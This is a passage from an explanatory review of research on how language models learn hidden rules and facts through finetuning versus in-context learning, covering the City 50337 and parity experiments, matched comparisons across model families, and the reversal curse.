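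Parity Learning provides the best reply to this objection. Some of its documents each determine the value of one variable on their own, because variables can appear more than once in a sum. If A + A + B + B + C is odd, the repeated variables cancel and C must be 1. About 6% of the documents are like this, assuming that sums of four, five and six terms are equally common. A random sample of 200 would include about twelve of them, enough to determine roughly six of the eight variables. A model that used only these documents and guessed the remaining variables would be right almost 90% of the time.

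GPT-3.5's score, close to 60%, was no better than its baseline. It apparently missed even the values that it could have read from one document, so a shortage of documents is a poor explanation for its failure. The same calculation makes the memorisation explanation slightly more plausible, since a finetuned model would need to remember only one suitable document per variable. But it would still have to recall that document and do the cancelling, which the original model failed to do with the text in context.

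### What if the weights hold something in between?

The first premise leaves out the possibility that the weights hold a partial summary, rather than memorised documents or the finished answer. For example, they might hold "City 50337 is somewhere in western Europe", which the model narrows down to Paris only when asked.

In the Coins task, the documents repeat the same few programs, and copies of a program that end in H are identical, so the model can't store the flips as separate events. It can store only a summary of them, namely how often to predict H.

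A model with this tendency still has to turn it into an answer about the coin's bias. The researchers checked whether the stated biases matched the exaggerated tendencies the models had learned, rather than the true biases. Counting the learned tendencies as the correct answers didn't change multiple-choice scores. When the models had to write code that specified the bias, it lowered GPT-3.5's score and raised GPT-4's. The researchers call the results inconclusive.

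Partial summaries weaken the argument's conclusion without overturning it. A model that has learned that City 50337 is in western Europe has inferred something that no document states, so it has done more than memorise. If the summary contained little more than the documents themselves, the second premise would apply and the model should have had trouble using it. We can't tell from the argument how much of the inference happened in training and how much was left for the forward pass, so it is safer to conclude only that the model did at least some of it in training.

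### The function tasks

The argument is weakest for Functions and Mixture of Functions. With the documents in context, GPT-3.5 beat its baseline on most questions about them, so the third premise is partly false in these two cases.

A memorised table would also be unusually useful in the Functions task. The inputs ran from −99 to 98, and the training data contained about 13 examples of each input for each function. A model that remembered only that *f*(0) = 2 and *f*(1) = 5 could guess the function 3*x* + 2 when asked, without having learned the rule in training.

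One reply is that finetuned models did better overall than the original model did in context, so recalling examples and working from them would have to be more effective than reading them. Another is that finetuned models could often predict outputs for inputs outside the training range. In one author's informal check, a model finetuned on 1.75*x* did so with 82% accuracy. These outputs weren't among the training examples, though the model could have extrapolated from examples it had memorised. Neither reply is as convincing as the parity result.

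Mixture of Functions is harder to interpret because the functions have no names. Before asking the model which two functions it had used, the researchers showed it a prompt in the training format with the outputs blanked out, because this improved its answers. That prompt could have led the model to predict the missing outputs internally and then recognise the functions from its predictions. If so, the model did part of the inference when it was asked the question, even though finetuning had taught it what to predict.

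### Linking a name to a known concept

The behavioural argument doesn't establish what finetuning changes. The researcher Steven Byrnes suggested a simple account soon after the paper came out. In his account, GPT-3.5 already has some internal representation of "*x* − 176", since it can discuss that function when a user writes it down. At first, a made-up function name activates this representation only weakly, along with many others. Each gradient step strengthens whichever links improve the predictions, until the name reliably activates the right representation. Everything else, including the ability to describe the function in words or Python, was there before finetuning.

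When Evans was asked about this in the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, he pointed to the wide range of functions the models learned and to the mixtures, which combine two functions in an unusual way. But he largely accepted the account as an explanation. He thought the model might represent the named function much as it would represent 3*x* + 1 if someone wrote that down, and he mentioned very preliminary evidence for this from a simpler task.

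The researchers also replied that the models were much more reliable at predicting the training data than at stating the rule, so learning to predict doesn't guarantee being able to explain. One of them then compared prediction and explanation for each finetuned model and function, using inputs outside the training range. The correlation was only about 0.16, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The model that did well on 1.75*x* gave definitions such as 2*x* and 3.5*x*, which fitted its own predictions much worse than the true function did.

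This is hard to explain if a single link supports both abilities. The model may have one representation that is good enough for predictions and a less precise one that it uses for definitions. However, the check was informal, and noise in the scores would also lower the correlation.

### What a single vector can do

Wang and colleagues, who found that LoRA on one layer of Gemma mostly added a vector along a single line, measured this with cosine similarity. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite:

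cosine similarity = (*a*·*b*) / (|*a*||*b*|)

The researchers compared the vectors that LoRA added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. Almost every pair had a similarity close to 1 or −1. They also averaged the vectors from the training example and added the result to the original model. For the function 3*x* + 2, this let the model answer questions about the rule, though less consistently than with LoRA.

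A single vector holds only a few thousand numbers, so it's unlikely to store thousands of documents in a form the model could recall. The rest of the network was unchanged and had never been trained on the documents, so the model's answers about Tokyo probably drew on its earlier training. This supports Byrnes's account quite directly, although it shows only that a vector can be enough, not that GPT-3.5 learned one.

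The vector can be hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues finetuned Gemma to make cautious choices, the words closest to the added vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. But for Tokyo, the closest words included "URI" and "engender", which have no obvious connection to the city. The researchers didn't test Coins, Parity Learning or Mixture of Functions.

Other research has found that small additions to a model can have large effects. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) trained only the vectors for new tokens, using statements such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*. The models then mostly, but not consistently, did better than chance at judging unseen statements such as *a* < *c*. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to improve a model's written reasoning and reproduced much of the gain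 from full finetuning. That task has no hidden structure to find, so the result is only a parallel.

A model can form a link in training without reasoning correctly. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that models draw conclusions from their training by associating concepts, whether or not one causes the other. In their experiments with five language models, these associations produced correct generalisations when the concepts were causally related and hallucinations when they weren't.

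### When the new knowledge ends up in the wrong place

Finetuning can also teach a model to predict distances to a new city without adding that city to its internal map. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on seven geometric tasks involving 5,075 real cities, including distances, angles and compass directions. The models' hidden states came to resemble a world map. Park then added 100 fictional cities in the Atlantic by finetuning on one task at a time, with some of the original data mixed in.

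Finetuning on angles helped the model use the new Atlantic cities in all the other tasks, while finetuning on distances helped only with distances. To see where the model had placed the new cities, Park trained a linear probe to read locations from the model's hidden states for 4,000 ordinary cities. In models finetuned on pairs of tasks, the probe's errors for the Atlantic cities were nearly ten times larger when one of the tasks was distance. A model trained with these cities from the start located them as well as any others, so the errors weren't caused by the cities being in the ocean.

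In practice, this is close to a partial summary, since the model stored enough to predict distances but not in a form that other tasks could use. This failure also makes GPT-3.5's success with mostly the same kind of information more surprising. GPT-3.5 may have succeeded because it already knew about Paris, while the Atlantic cities matched nothing the small models knew. The errors in the original experiment fit this explanation. Finetuned GPT-3.5 could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city, which suggests that it was choosing among familiar names rather than calculating a precise position.

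Dai and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary facts. They copied a model's hidden state for the first item in a chained question from one layer into another. This added no new information, but accuracy rose 2.2- to 6.2-fold. For the largest Qwen2.5 model they tested, accuracy on the biomedical questions rose from 12% to 50%, compared with 19% when they copied a state from an unrelated fact. They picked the layers after seeing which worked best, so these figures are an upper limit.

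They also repeated this scan after every epoch for some of the facts. Copying rarely helped before the model had memorised the facts. Afterwards, it worked between certain layers, and the range of useful layers then grew. In some cases the range grew until the model could answer without copying. In others it stopped growing too early, probably because the model already predicted the training answers so well that the gradient was close to zero. So a model can memorise a fact, and even hold it in a usable form, without being able to reason with it.

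### An experiment that could decide

The missing test is to give the finetuned model the same documents in its context and examine its internals as it learns. This requires open weights. Gemma with LoRA on a single layer would be a reasonable choice, since it has already learned to identify Tokyo with that setup.

The random errors in the distance documents offer a simple test for memorisation. A model that has memorised a document should repeat its error, while one that has learned only where the city is should predict the true distance, because the error can't be inferred from the city's location. The test would require the same error in every phrasing of a given distance.

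Next, they should put the documents in the finetuned model's context under a code name it has never seen. Some of these tests should use cities that weren't in the finetuning data, so that the model can't succeed just by favouring the cities it trained on. If the finetuned model can name the city in cases where the original model couldn't, finetuning has improved its skill and the third premise is false for the finetuned model.

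The most informative test would transfer a hidden state between the models. If a prompt starts with "City 50337", the state at the code name can't depend on the question that follows. Researchers could copy this state from an early layer of the finetuned model into the original one and then ask what people eat there. The original model has no memorised documents to consult, so an answer that fits Paris would mean that the copied state already contained most of the solution. The three possibilities predict different results:

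| What the weights hold | Predicted distances | Effect of the copied state |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised documents | Repeat the random errors | Little or none |
| A partial summary | Closer to the true distances | Answers fit the region but not the city |
| The city's identity | Closer to the true distances | Answers fit Paris |

A model could hold more than one of these, so the timing matters too. According to Evans, *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) found that small transformers memorise first and generalise later. Running all the tests at frequent checkpoints would show whether the same happens here. If the finetuned model can name Paris before the copied state has any effect, it must be working out much of the answer when asked. If both appear together, the model probably learned the answer during training.

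Parity Learning should come next, because linking names to concepts is harder there. Connecting a variable to 1 usually improves the predictions only if the model already knows something about the other variables in the sum. Documents in which the other variables cancel might let the model start learning these connections, and researchers could test this by removing those documents from the training data.

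## Which method learns a hidden rule better when the data are matched?

The hidden-structure experiments used far more documents for finetuning than for in-context learning, so they don't show which method learns more from the same documents. Other studies have compared the methods on more equal terms, but their results conflict on which is better.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives both methods the same examples and the same model, since larger models tend to learn better either way. Each method has to perform at its best, which for finetuning means choosing a good learning rate and number of epochs, and the scores have to measure the same thing. Ghosh and colleagues add that researchers should define the task precisely and make sure the model hasn't already seen the answers in pretraining.

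Many early comparisons used a different model for each method. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that researchers had often compared in-context learning in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, to finetuning in RoBERTa, which has 350 million. In-context learning seemed to generalise better to unfamiliar questions, but the difference in size could have been the reason.

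The researchers repeated the comparison with Meta's OPT models, in seven sizes from 125 million to 30 billion weights. Each model got 16 examples, either in its context or as training data for 40 epochs, and they ran everything with ten different sets of examples. In the main task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. A harder set of questions tests whether the model is only looking for shared words. For example, "the judge thanked the clerk" doesn't imply "the clerk thanked the judge", even though both sentences use the same words.

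On the harder questions, after examples from the RTE dataset, the 30-billion-weight model learning in context scored 9 points higher than the finetuned 350-million-weight model. But when the models were the same size, finetuning was ahead by 12 points at 6.7 billion weights and 11 points at 13 billion, and behind by 2 points at 30 billion. Finetuning also did better at most sizes in a similar test with the Pythia family of models.

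Mosbach and colleagues conclude that finetuning did better even with the largest OPT model, but this seems to depend on how they chose the training stage to test. When they picked the stage with the best accuracy on ordinary questions, the two methods were about equal at that size. Finetuning looked better when they picked the stage using the harder questions themselves, which gave it information that in-context learning didn't have.

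### Shortcuts in arithmetic, code and logic

Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, reached the opposite conclusion. They built four tasks in which every problem has a shortcut that the prompt never mentions:

- **Expression calculation.** In (2+3)+(-1-4+5)*(10+6+2-8), the second bracket is zero, so the answer is just 2+3. The same bracket is zero in every problem.
- **Code reading.** A program defines a complicated function that has no effect on its output, and the model has to predict what the program prints.
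- **Relation reasoning.** The model sees a list of links between cities and decides whether city A is connected to city Z. Most of the links are irrelevant.
- **Boolean functions.** The model has to evaluate a combination of true and false statements, and one part is enough to settle the answer.

The researchers tested seven models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. They put up to 32 solved problems in the context, or finetuned the model on 1,600 problems for one epoch. The averages across the seven models are:

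| Task | Original model | Finetuned | In context | Models that did better in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression calculation | 27% | 75% | 59% | 3 of 7 |
| Code reading | 37% | 49% | 63% | 7 of 7 |
| Relation reasoning | 36% | 49% | 66% | 7 of 7 |
| Boolean functions | 59% | 57% | 68% | 7 of 7 |

In-context learning clearly did better on three of the tasks and used much less data. Finetuning used 1,600 samples, which is 50 times as many as the 32 used for in-context learning, not "thousands of times more training samples" as the paper's abstract claims.

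The paper also understates the exception, expression calculation. Finetuning led by 21 to 40 points on four models, one of which, Yi-6B, isn't from Alibaba's Qwen family, but the paper describes the advantage as slight and limited to Qwen models. For the largest Qwen model, putting the solved problems in context lowered accuracy from 78% to 68%, while finetuning raised it to 89%.

Some of the other finetuning results look like failed training. On Boolean functions, finetuning reduced the same Qwen model's accuracy from 72% to 42%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing randomly between the two possible answers. In seven of the 21 comparisons outside expression calculation, the finetuned model did worse than the original.

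Part of the improvement from either method probably came from learning what form the answer should take. On the city questions, where the answer is true or false, three of the original models scored only about 20%. Guessing at random between the two should score much higher, so these models probably often gave some other kind of answer.

The scores also don't show whether a model noticed the shortcut, because it can get the right answer by doing the whole calculation. To investigate this, Yin and colleagues changed the test problems so that the shortcut no longer worked, for example by making the zero bracket non-zero. They report that models with examples in context handled the changed problems better, and count this in favour of in-context learning. But a model that relied completely on the shortcut would fail them, so the result could mean that the in-context models used the shortcut less.

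The researchers suggest an explanation for their results: in-context learning makes the model switch to a different way of solving the problem. In GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, they identified the six attention heads that mattered most for expression calculation. Finetuning replaced only one of these, while in-context learning replaced almost all of them. But GPT-Neo is one of the three models that did better on this task with in-context learning. The explanation would be more convincing if the pattern reversed in the four models that did better with finetuning.

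### Strings from an invented grammar

In Ghosh and colleagues' task, a model sees strings from an artificial language and has to learn which strings the language allows. It can't rely on knowledge of arithmetic or logic to do this.

In one of their languages, the strings consist of short blocks of digits. One kind of block is either 31 or 123, another is 65 or 645, and a third is 87 or 987. Further rules determine the order of the blocks, and a complete string has 15 or 24 blocks. For example, 65 31 87 is a valid stretch of a string, though the model's input has no gaps between blocks. Changing the 1 to a 2 gives 65 32 87, which the rules can't produce.

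A model's loss on new valid strings doesn't by itself show how well the model has learned the rules. Finetuning and in-context learning use different weights and prompts, and either difference could raise or lower the loss for reasons unrelated to the rules. A model can also get better at predicting digits in general, which lowers the loss on invalid strings too.

The researchers therefore compare the model's loss on valid strings with its loss on strings that contain a single error. Suppose the results for six strings are:

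- **Valid strings:** 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3
- **Strings with an error:** 1.1, 1.5 and 1.6

There are nine ways to pair a valid string with an invalid one. The valid string has the lower loss in eight of them. In the exception, the valid string has a loss of 1.3 and the invalid one has a loss of 1.1. The score, called the AUC, is therefore 8/9, or 0.89. A model that couldn't tell valid strings from invalid ones would score about 0.5.

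The AUC wouldn't change if putting examples in the context raised every loss by the same amount, so it is a better basis for comparison than the loss itself. But a bias that affected some strings more than others could still change the AUC.

The experiment covered 18 models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. Both methods used the same strings, ranging in number from one to 1,024, or to as many as fit in the context. Repeating the examples up to 16 times made the in-context learning results worse.

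With 512 examples, every finetuned model scored above 0.99, regardless of size. In-context learning scores varied much more between models. With up to 32 examples, the average score ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Newer and larger models weren't always better. Llama 2 with 7 billion weights did better than Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion did better than Mistral with 12 billion.

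Finetuning was better for most models, and its lead grew with the number of examples. In-context learning came close in a few, including Mistral 7B. A longer context didn't close the gap, since Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both stopped improving before they reached the maximum of 1,536 examples.

The choice of symbols also made a big difference to in-context learning. The researchers kept the grammar the same but replaced the digits with letters or with tokens that were rare in pretraining. Qwen 2.5 7B did worst in context with the rare tokens, while the change affected finetuning much less. This fits the idea that in-context learning relies on what the model already knows about its input. Meaningless letters helped in the changed-arithmetic experiment, but the model had seen those letters often in pretraining.

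The tie between the two methods on altered versions of the language is hard to interpret. In the closest version, the block 132 replaces 123. A model that had learned the original rules perfectly would treat 132 as a mistake, so a low score on an altered language doesn't necessarily mean that a model generalised badly.

Finetuning had a small advantage because it could use the best of 50 epochs, while in-context learning had only five repetition settings. That seems unlikely to explain such large differences. A more serious limitation is that the researchers used only full finetuning and mostly kept its settings fixed, apart from the number of epochs.

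### The same accuracy with different biases

In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) matched the data even more closely by giving both methods the same examples in the same order.

Each example is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 with the label "Baz" or "Rud". If you plot the pairs as points on a square, a straight line separates the two labels. The hidden rule is the angle of that line. At 0° or 90°, only one number matters, and at 45° the label depends roughly on which number is larger.

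Llama 3 8B learned at similar speeds and reached similar accuracy with both methods, using up to 200 examples of each label. But its answers for all 10,000 possible pairs showed that the two methods led to different mistakes.

In-context learning favoured comparing the two numbers. When the true angle was 30° or 60°, the line that best fitted the model's answers was shifted towards 45°. With only a few examples, the model also tended to give a pair the same label as an example that shared one of its numbers. Finetuning did better at 0°, 45° and 90° too, but its answers shifted less towards 45°.

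The order of the labels could also mislead the in-context model. When Baz and Rud strictly alternated, the model gave the next label in the sequence, whatever the numbers were. It did this even when the prompt already showed the same pair with the other label. More complicated patterns, such as one that repeated every eight examples, had little or no effect.

Finetuning changed the model's hidden states much more than putting the examples in context did. After finetuning, the hidden states from the middle layers on collapsed into two groups, one for each label, that pointed in opposite directions. With the examples in context, the hidden states still varied with the particular numbers. LoRA reduced the collapse but did not eliminate it.

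Confavreux and colleagues predict that this collapse could make it harder for a finetuned model to transfer what it has learned to other tasks. This is plausible because information about the numbers may be harder to use once the hidden states mainly reflect the label. But they found only a correlation between the hidden states and the models' biases. After training on distances, the finetuned city models could also answer questions about countries and food, so finetuning doesn't always leave a model with only the answer to its training task.

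### How much does the training explain?

Yin and colleagues finetuned for a single epoch, which Ghosh and colleagues consider too little. In Ghosh and colleagues' own experiment, the median best epoch was 7.5 for Llama 2 and 37 for Llama 3.

However, the number of epochs alone doesn't determine how much training a model receives. Yin and colleagues trained on 1,600 problems in batches of eight, so one epoch was 200 updates. A model trained on 64 strings in batches of eight would need 25 epochs to get as many. Yin and colleagues also found that one model's accuracy levelled off after about 100 updates. This isn't strong evidence that the model had learned all it could, because the learning rate was falling throughout that part of training.

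More training would probably have helped the finetuned models that did worse than the original models. But training length is unlikely to explain every case where in-context learning did better, because on Clinic-150 in-context learning outperformed even 30 epochs of finetuning.

The best evidence on tuning comes from Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models on 23 tasks from Big-Bench Hard, such as following directions and tracking shuffled objects. To choose the learning rate and number of epochs without using the test questions, they had the model predict each new example before training on it and kept the settings that gave the best predictions.

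| Model size | 30 examples: in context | 30 examples: finetuned | 150 examples: in context | 150 examples: finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 37% | 27% | 38% | 51% |
| 9 billion | 57% | 53% | 57% | 70% |
| 27 billion | 65% | 63% | 64% | 73% |

In-context learning did better with 30 examples at every size, and finetuning did better with about 150. The extra examples hardly helped in-context learning, even though the researchers reported its best score from several prompt lengths. Two studies using the same models and tasks could therefore reach opposite conclusions just because one had more data.

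When finetuning overtakes in-context learning also depends on how well the researchers finetune. When they used one setting for all 23 tasks instead of tuning each separately, the 9-billion-parameter model lost 9.5 points with 150 examples, most of its lead over in-context learning. With 30 examples, switching from full finetuning to LoRA raised the same model's score from 53% to 59%, slightly above in-context learning. For ordinary finetuning, the best overall setting at every model size was 15 epochs, the most they tried, so longer training might have helped.

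Bornschein and colleagues also combined the methods by finetuning on prompts that contained several examples and then including examples at test time. The combination did better on average than either method alone. With 150 examples, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 79%.

### Model size and scoring

The gap between the two methods narrowed as the Gemma models got larger. In-context learning's advantage with 30 examples fell from 10 points to 2, and finetuning's advantage with 150 examples fell from 13 points to 8. The OPT models show a similar change, but only from 13 billion weights to 30 billion, the largest size.

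None of these studies finetuned a model with more than 30 billion weights. Frontier models are much better at learning in context, and their written reasoning might help them find some of these rules. The models here mostly had to answer directly. Ghosh and colleagues expect larger models to do better with both methods, and they expect finetuning to remain the better method on new strings from the same language, but they didn't test this.

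The choice of score probably explains less of the disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues criticise Mosbach and colleagues for using a measure that isn't comparable between the methods. That seems too harsh, because Mosbach and colleagues checked whether the right answer had a higher probability than the wrong one, which is much like comparing valid and invalid strings. When Ghosh and colleagues applied their own test to a similar sentence task, finetuning again did better.

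But a single score may not show what a model has learned. In the number-pair experiment, both methods were about equally accurate, and only the full set of predictions showed that in-context learning had a stronger bias toward comparing numbers than finetuning did.

### Does the kind of rule decide it?

The rules in these experiments are of very different kinds. A model that translates English words into French in context has already learned both languages and mainly has to infer the task from the examples, whereas a model trained on an invented grammar has to learn the rules themselves.

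This might explain why finetuning did so well on the grammars. It also fits the results on Parity-20, a task in which the model reads a string of twenty 0s and 1s and has to write "Even" or "Odd" for each digit. Bornschein and colleagues found that the largest Gemma 2 model got less than 2% of the strings right with 300 examples in context, but 100% after finetuning on about 100 examples. In-context learning also did badly when they swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no" in a task about following directions, and finetuning did better. An instruction explaining the swap helped the finetuned models further.

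On familiar tasks, there is often little difference. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave a small Qwen model 16 examples of each of six simple tasks. They were mainly interested in another way of editing weights, but they also compared the two usual methods. In-context learning averaged 89%, and four versions of finetuning averaged 87% to 88%. These averages conceal some large differences:

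| Task | In context | Four kinds of finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number | 81% | 99–100% |
| Naming a country's capital | 97% | 87–89% |
| Translating English into French | 87% | 74–79% |

In-context learning isn't always better when the rule is familiar. Finetuning succeeded at doubling numbers. Expression calculation is another exception, since the models already knew some arithmetic. GPT-3.5 also already knew about Paris, but could identify it as a hidden city only after finetuning.

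How well a model learns a rule in context may depend on its earlier training as much as on the rule. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022) tested whether models apply a general rule to new cases or judge them by their similarity to earlier examples. Small transformers trained on artificial data were more rule-like when they learned through their weights, and relied largely on similarity when they learned in context. But language models trained on ordinary text were much more rule-like in context, especially the larger ones. The small models also became more rule-like in context when their training data included simple rules.

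This could help explain why in-context learning varies so much between language models. Two models of the same size could respond very differently to the same prompt if their pretraining favored different kinds of rule. Finetuning also starts from the pretrained weights, but it can change them to fit the new examples. Ghosh and colleagues found that the two methods' losses on individual strings became less similar as the number of examples grew, which suggests that the methods learned the language somewhat differently.

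The matched comparisons use test questions with nearly the same form as the examples, such as another string to judge or another pair of numbers to label. They don't test questions in a different form, such as "What is City 50337?" A fair version of the city experiment would put 200 documents in the context and finetune the same model on only those 200, with enough epochs to give finetuning a good chance of succeeding.

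## Which method generalises better from facts the documents state?

A question can be hard even when the documents state the relevant fact, because it may reverse that fact (asking who B is when the documents say "A is B") or require combining it with another. On such questions, models usually do better with the documents in context than after finetuning on them, although the opposite happened with City 50337.

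### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, finetuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They put the name first in 30 facts and the description first in another 30, and rephrased each fact 30 times without changing its order. They presented a further 30 facts in both orders so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed.

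The largest GPT-3 model could answer questions only in the order it had seen:

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When tested on the reversed facts, the model also gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. In one run, the average log probability was −10.5 for the correct name and −10.3 for a random one. The researchers also tried other training settings, Meta's Llama models and a dataset of 40,000 documents, but none of these helped.

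GPT-3 could reverse a fact given in its context. Even the smallest version, with 350 million weights, got at least 97% right. But the test was very easy, because the prompt contained three worked examples and then only the one statement the model needed. The test also didn't compare in-context learning with finetuning on the same documents.

GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name 79% of the parents of 1,000 celebrities, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When the researchers asked it for the children of the parents it had named, it gave the celebrity's name only 33% of the time, even though they counted one success in ten attempts as correct. This evidence is less direct, because the researchers didn't know whether GPT-4's training data had put the parent or the celebrity first.

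The loss function offers a partial explanation. Training on a sentence with the name first raises *p*(description | name), while the reversed question depends on *p*(name | description). Bayes' rule connects the two:

*p*(name | description) ∝ *p*(description | name) × *p*(name)

A model could therefore answer the reversed question by going through every name it knows and checking which one fits the description. But it would have to do this search when asked, because training doesn't reward it for storing the result. Berglund and colleagues call the gradient update "myopic" because it depends on predicting B from A, not on a later need to predict A from B.

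Researchers don't agree on what fully explains the reversal curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) lists several possible causes, including asymmetry in the weights and entangled representations of concepts. It also reports that adding a kind of regularising data to the training set overcomes the problem, even in a one-layer transformer. If so, predicting text from left to right doesn't make the curse unavoidable.

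*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a reversal also has to use the right inverse relation. A model that only swapped the names in "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" would be wrong, because Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's *son*.

### The same facts in context and in training

Lampinen and colleagues made a fairer comparison using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either finetuned the model on a set of documents or put all the documents in the prompt before the question.

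One of their datasets reused Berglund and colleagues' celebrities. Two others were collections of short statements, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", for testing reversals and syllogisms. The largest was a hierarchy of 110 categories, which the model had to learn from 2,200 short documents in the style of Wikipedia articles. The hierarchy has a realistic structure (dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, so dogs are warm-blooded), but invented words replace the real categories and properties.

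Because the experiments use invented words, they could understate how much better in-context learning is with ordinary language. In preliminary tests, the model did worse in context on the celebrity data when nonsense words replaced the names. Finetuning may make such words more familiar to the model.

For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in context, because the documents repeated many of the same facts and interfered with each other as the context got longer. The comparison is therefore not perfectly matched, though it was finetuning that got more text.

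The results depended on the type of question:

| Test | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity reversals | Give the name that fits a description | Near-perfect in context, near zero after finetuning |
| Nonsense reversals | Conclude that glon are less dangerous than femp | Better in context, by a smaller margin |
| Syllogisms | Combine two statements about invented groups | Better in context |
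| Reversals in the hierarchy | Turn round a statement about a category | Smaller gap than with the celebrities |
| Held-out categories | Infer a category's properties from its parent category | Little gain from either method |

The finetuned model scored so low on the celebrities partly because it preferred names it had produced as answers in training, while the correct names had appeared only at the start of sentences. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.5 Flash, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* dealt with this by also training the model to produce every name without a description. Plain finetuning still failed, even with 16 attempts at each question.

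Finetuning may have done better at reversals in the hierarchy because the model can get the answer without reversing anything. If all the other birds in the documents have wings, a model can guess that eagles do too, even if no document says so. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on a larger version of the hierarchy. With strong associations like this, ordinary training generalised fairly well to reversals. Scores fell when the researchers made associations less useful by taking the wrong options from the same part of the hierarchy as the right one.

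The hierarchy can also provide a second way to reach the answer. The follow-up study distinguishes strict reversals, where the model has to reverse one particular statement, from non-strict ones, where the answer also follows from a chain of other facts. Finetuned models that had learned to reason in writing did much better on non-strict reversals.

The held-out categories were hard because the documents gave only one fact about each, its parent category. The model had to infer everything else from what it knew about the parent. Cutting the documents to an eighth may have made this harder in context, since it could have removed some of the few sentences that mentioned a held-out category.

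The latest version of the paper claims an advantage for in-context learning on only "several types of inferences", which seems right given the table. The researchers finetuned only Gemini models, though other groups have found the reversal curse in many other models.

### Adding the model's own inferences to the training data

If a model can draw the right conclusions in context but not after finetuning, it can draw them first and then train on them. Lampinen and colleagues did this in four steps:

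1. The model reads one sentence and writes rephrasings and simple inferences. Their prompt includes the example "trillips are taller than zax", from which it follows that zax are shorter than trillips.
2. The model reads the full set of documents, followed by one target document, and writes out whatever follows from the target document in the light of the others.
3. The researchers add all this text to the original training data.
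4. They finetune the model on the larger dataset and test it without any documents in context.

After this, finetuning matched or beat in-context learning. It even improved on rephrased versions of facts stated in the original documents. The new text adds no evidence about the invented world, since everything in it follows from the documents. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the extra computation has made more of the existing information usable.

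Adding inferences to the training data helped only slightly when the researchers kept each document whole. It helped much more when they made every sentence a separate training example.

This is probably the trade-off Uzunoglu and colleagues described between reading information in the context and storing it in the weights. If a document says that trillips are taller than zax and then that zax are shorter than trillips, the first sentence makes the second easy to predict. If the second sentence appears alone, the model can predict it only if it has learned something about zax.

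In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found a more extreme version of this effect. They finetuned Qwen 2.5 models on 75 invented news items and asked questions about the consequences. For example, one item defines the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*)·*y*, so the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. The two smallest models did poorly either way, but the others did well with the news in context and much worse after plain finetuning. Training on questions and answers that the model had written itself closed most of the gap in mathematics and coding. But when the researchers put the news item in front of each question and answer during training, the model learned almost nothing, an effect they call contextual shadowing.

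For a strict reversal, the useful inference to add to the training data is the reversed statement, which is also the answer to the test question. The follow-up study concludes that this overlap most likely explains why the added text helped with strict reversals. The study then tested the model on a second hierarchy, which was in the training data without any added inferences, and the model did no better than with plain finetuning.

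So the finetuned model hadn't learned to reverse facts in general. The model did the reasoning in context, when it wrote the new sentences, and finetuning stored the results. The method still helps someone who wants the knowledge in the weights, but they have to anticipate which inferences people will need.

Training a model to reason from memory carried over better to the second hierarchy, but strict reversals remained difficult. One question asked which free-diver swam with the mythical Kraken. The model recalled more than twenty people one by one, rejecting each because the description didn't fit, before it reached Dominic Mullins. Bayes' rule suggests this search, which needs only facts in the order the model learned them. The search fails if the model never recalls the right name or misremembers a description, so scores stayed well below those with the documents in context.

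### Why does the better method change?

The two methods are plausibly good at different kinds of work. To reverse a fact about Daphne Barrington in context, the model has to find one sentence and copy the name from it, which attention is well suited to do. No sentence about City 50337 contains the word "Paris", so the model has to combine many clues that are each too weak to settle the answer.

Finetuning has the opposite strengths. Linking City 50337 to Paris helps the model predict every document about the city, but learning who directed "A Journey Through Time" doesn't help it predict a sentence that begins with the director's name. Training therefore favours inferring the hidden city but not storing the reversed fact.

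There is good evidence for the second half of this explanation. In one of the *Latent learning* experiments, a transformer trained on 20,000 facts and the reversals of 19,800 of them, but it got almost none of the other 200 reversals right. In another, the model learned codebooks, which match each input symbol with an output symbol. It could encode a message when the codebook was in context. Without the codebook in context, it couldn't use entries that it had never practised using, although it could recite them from memory.

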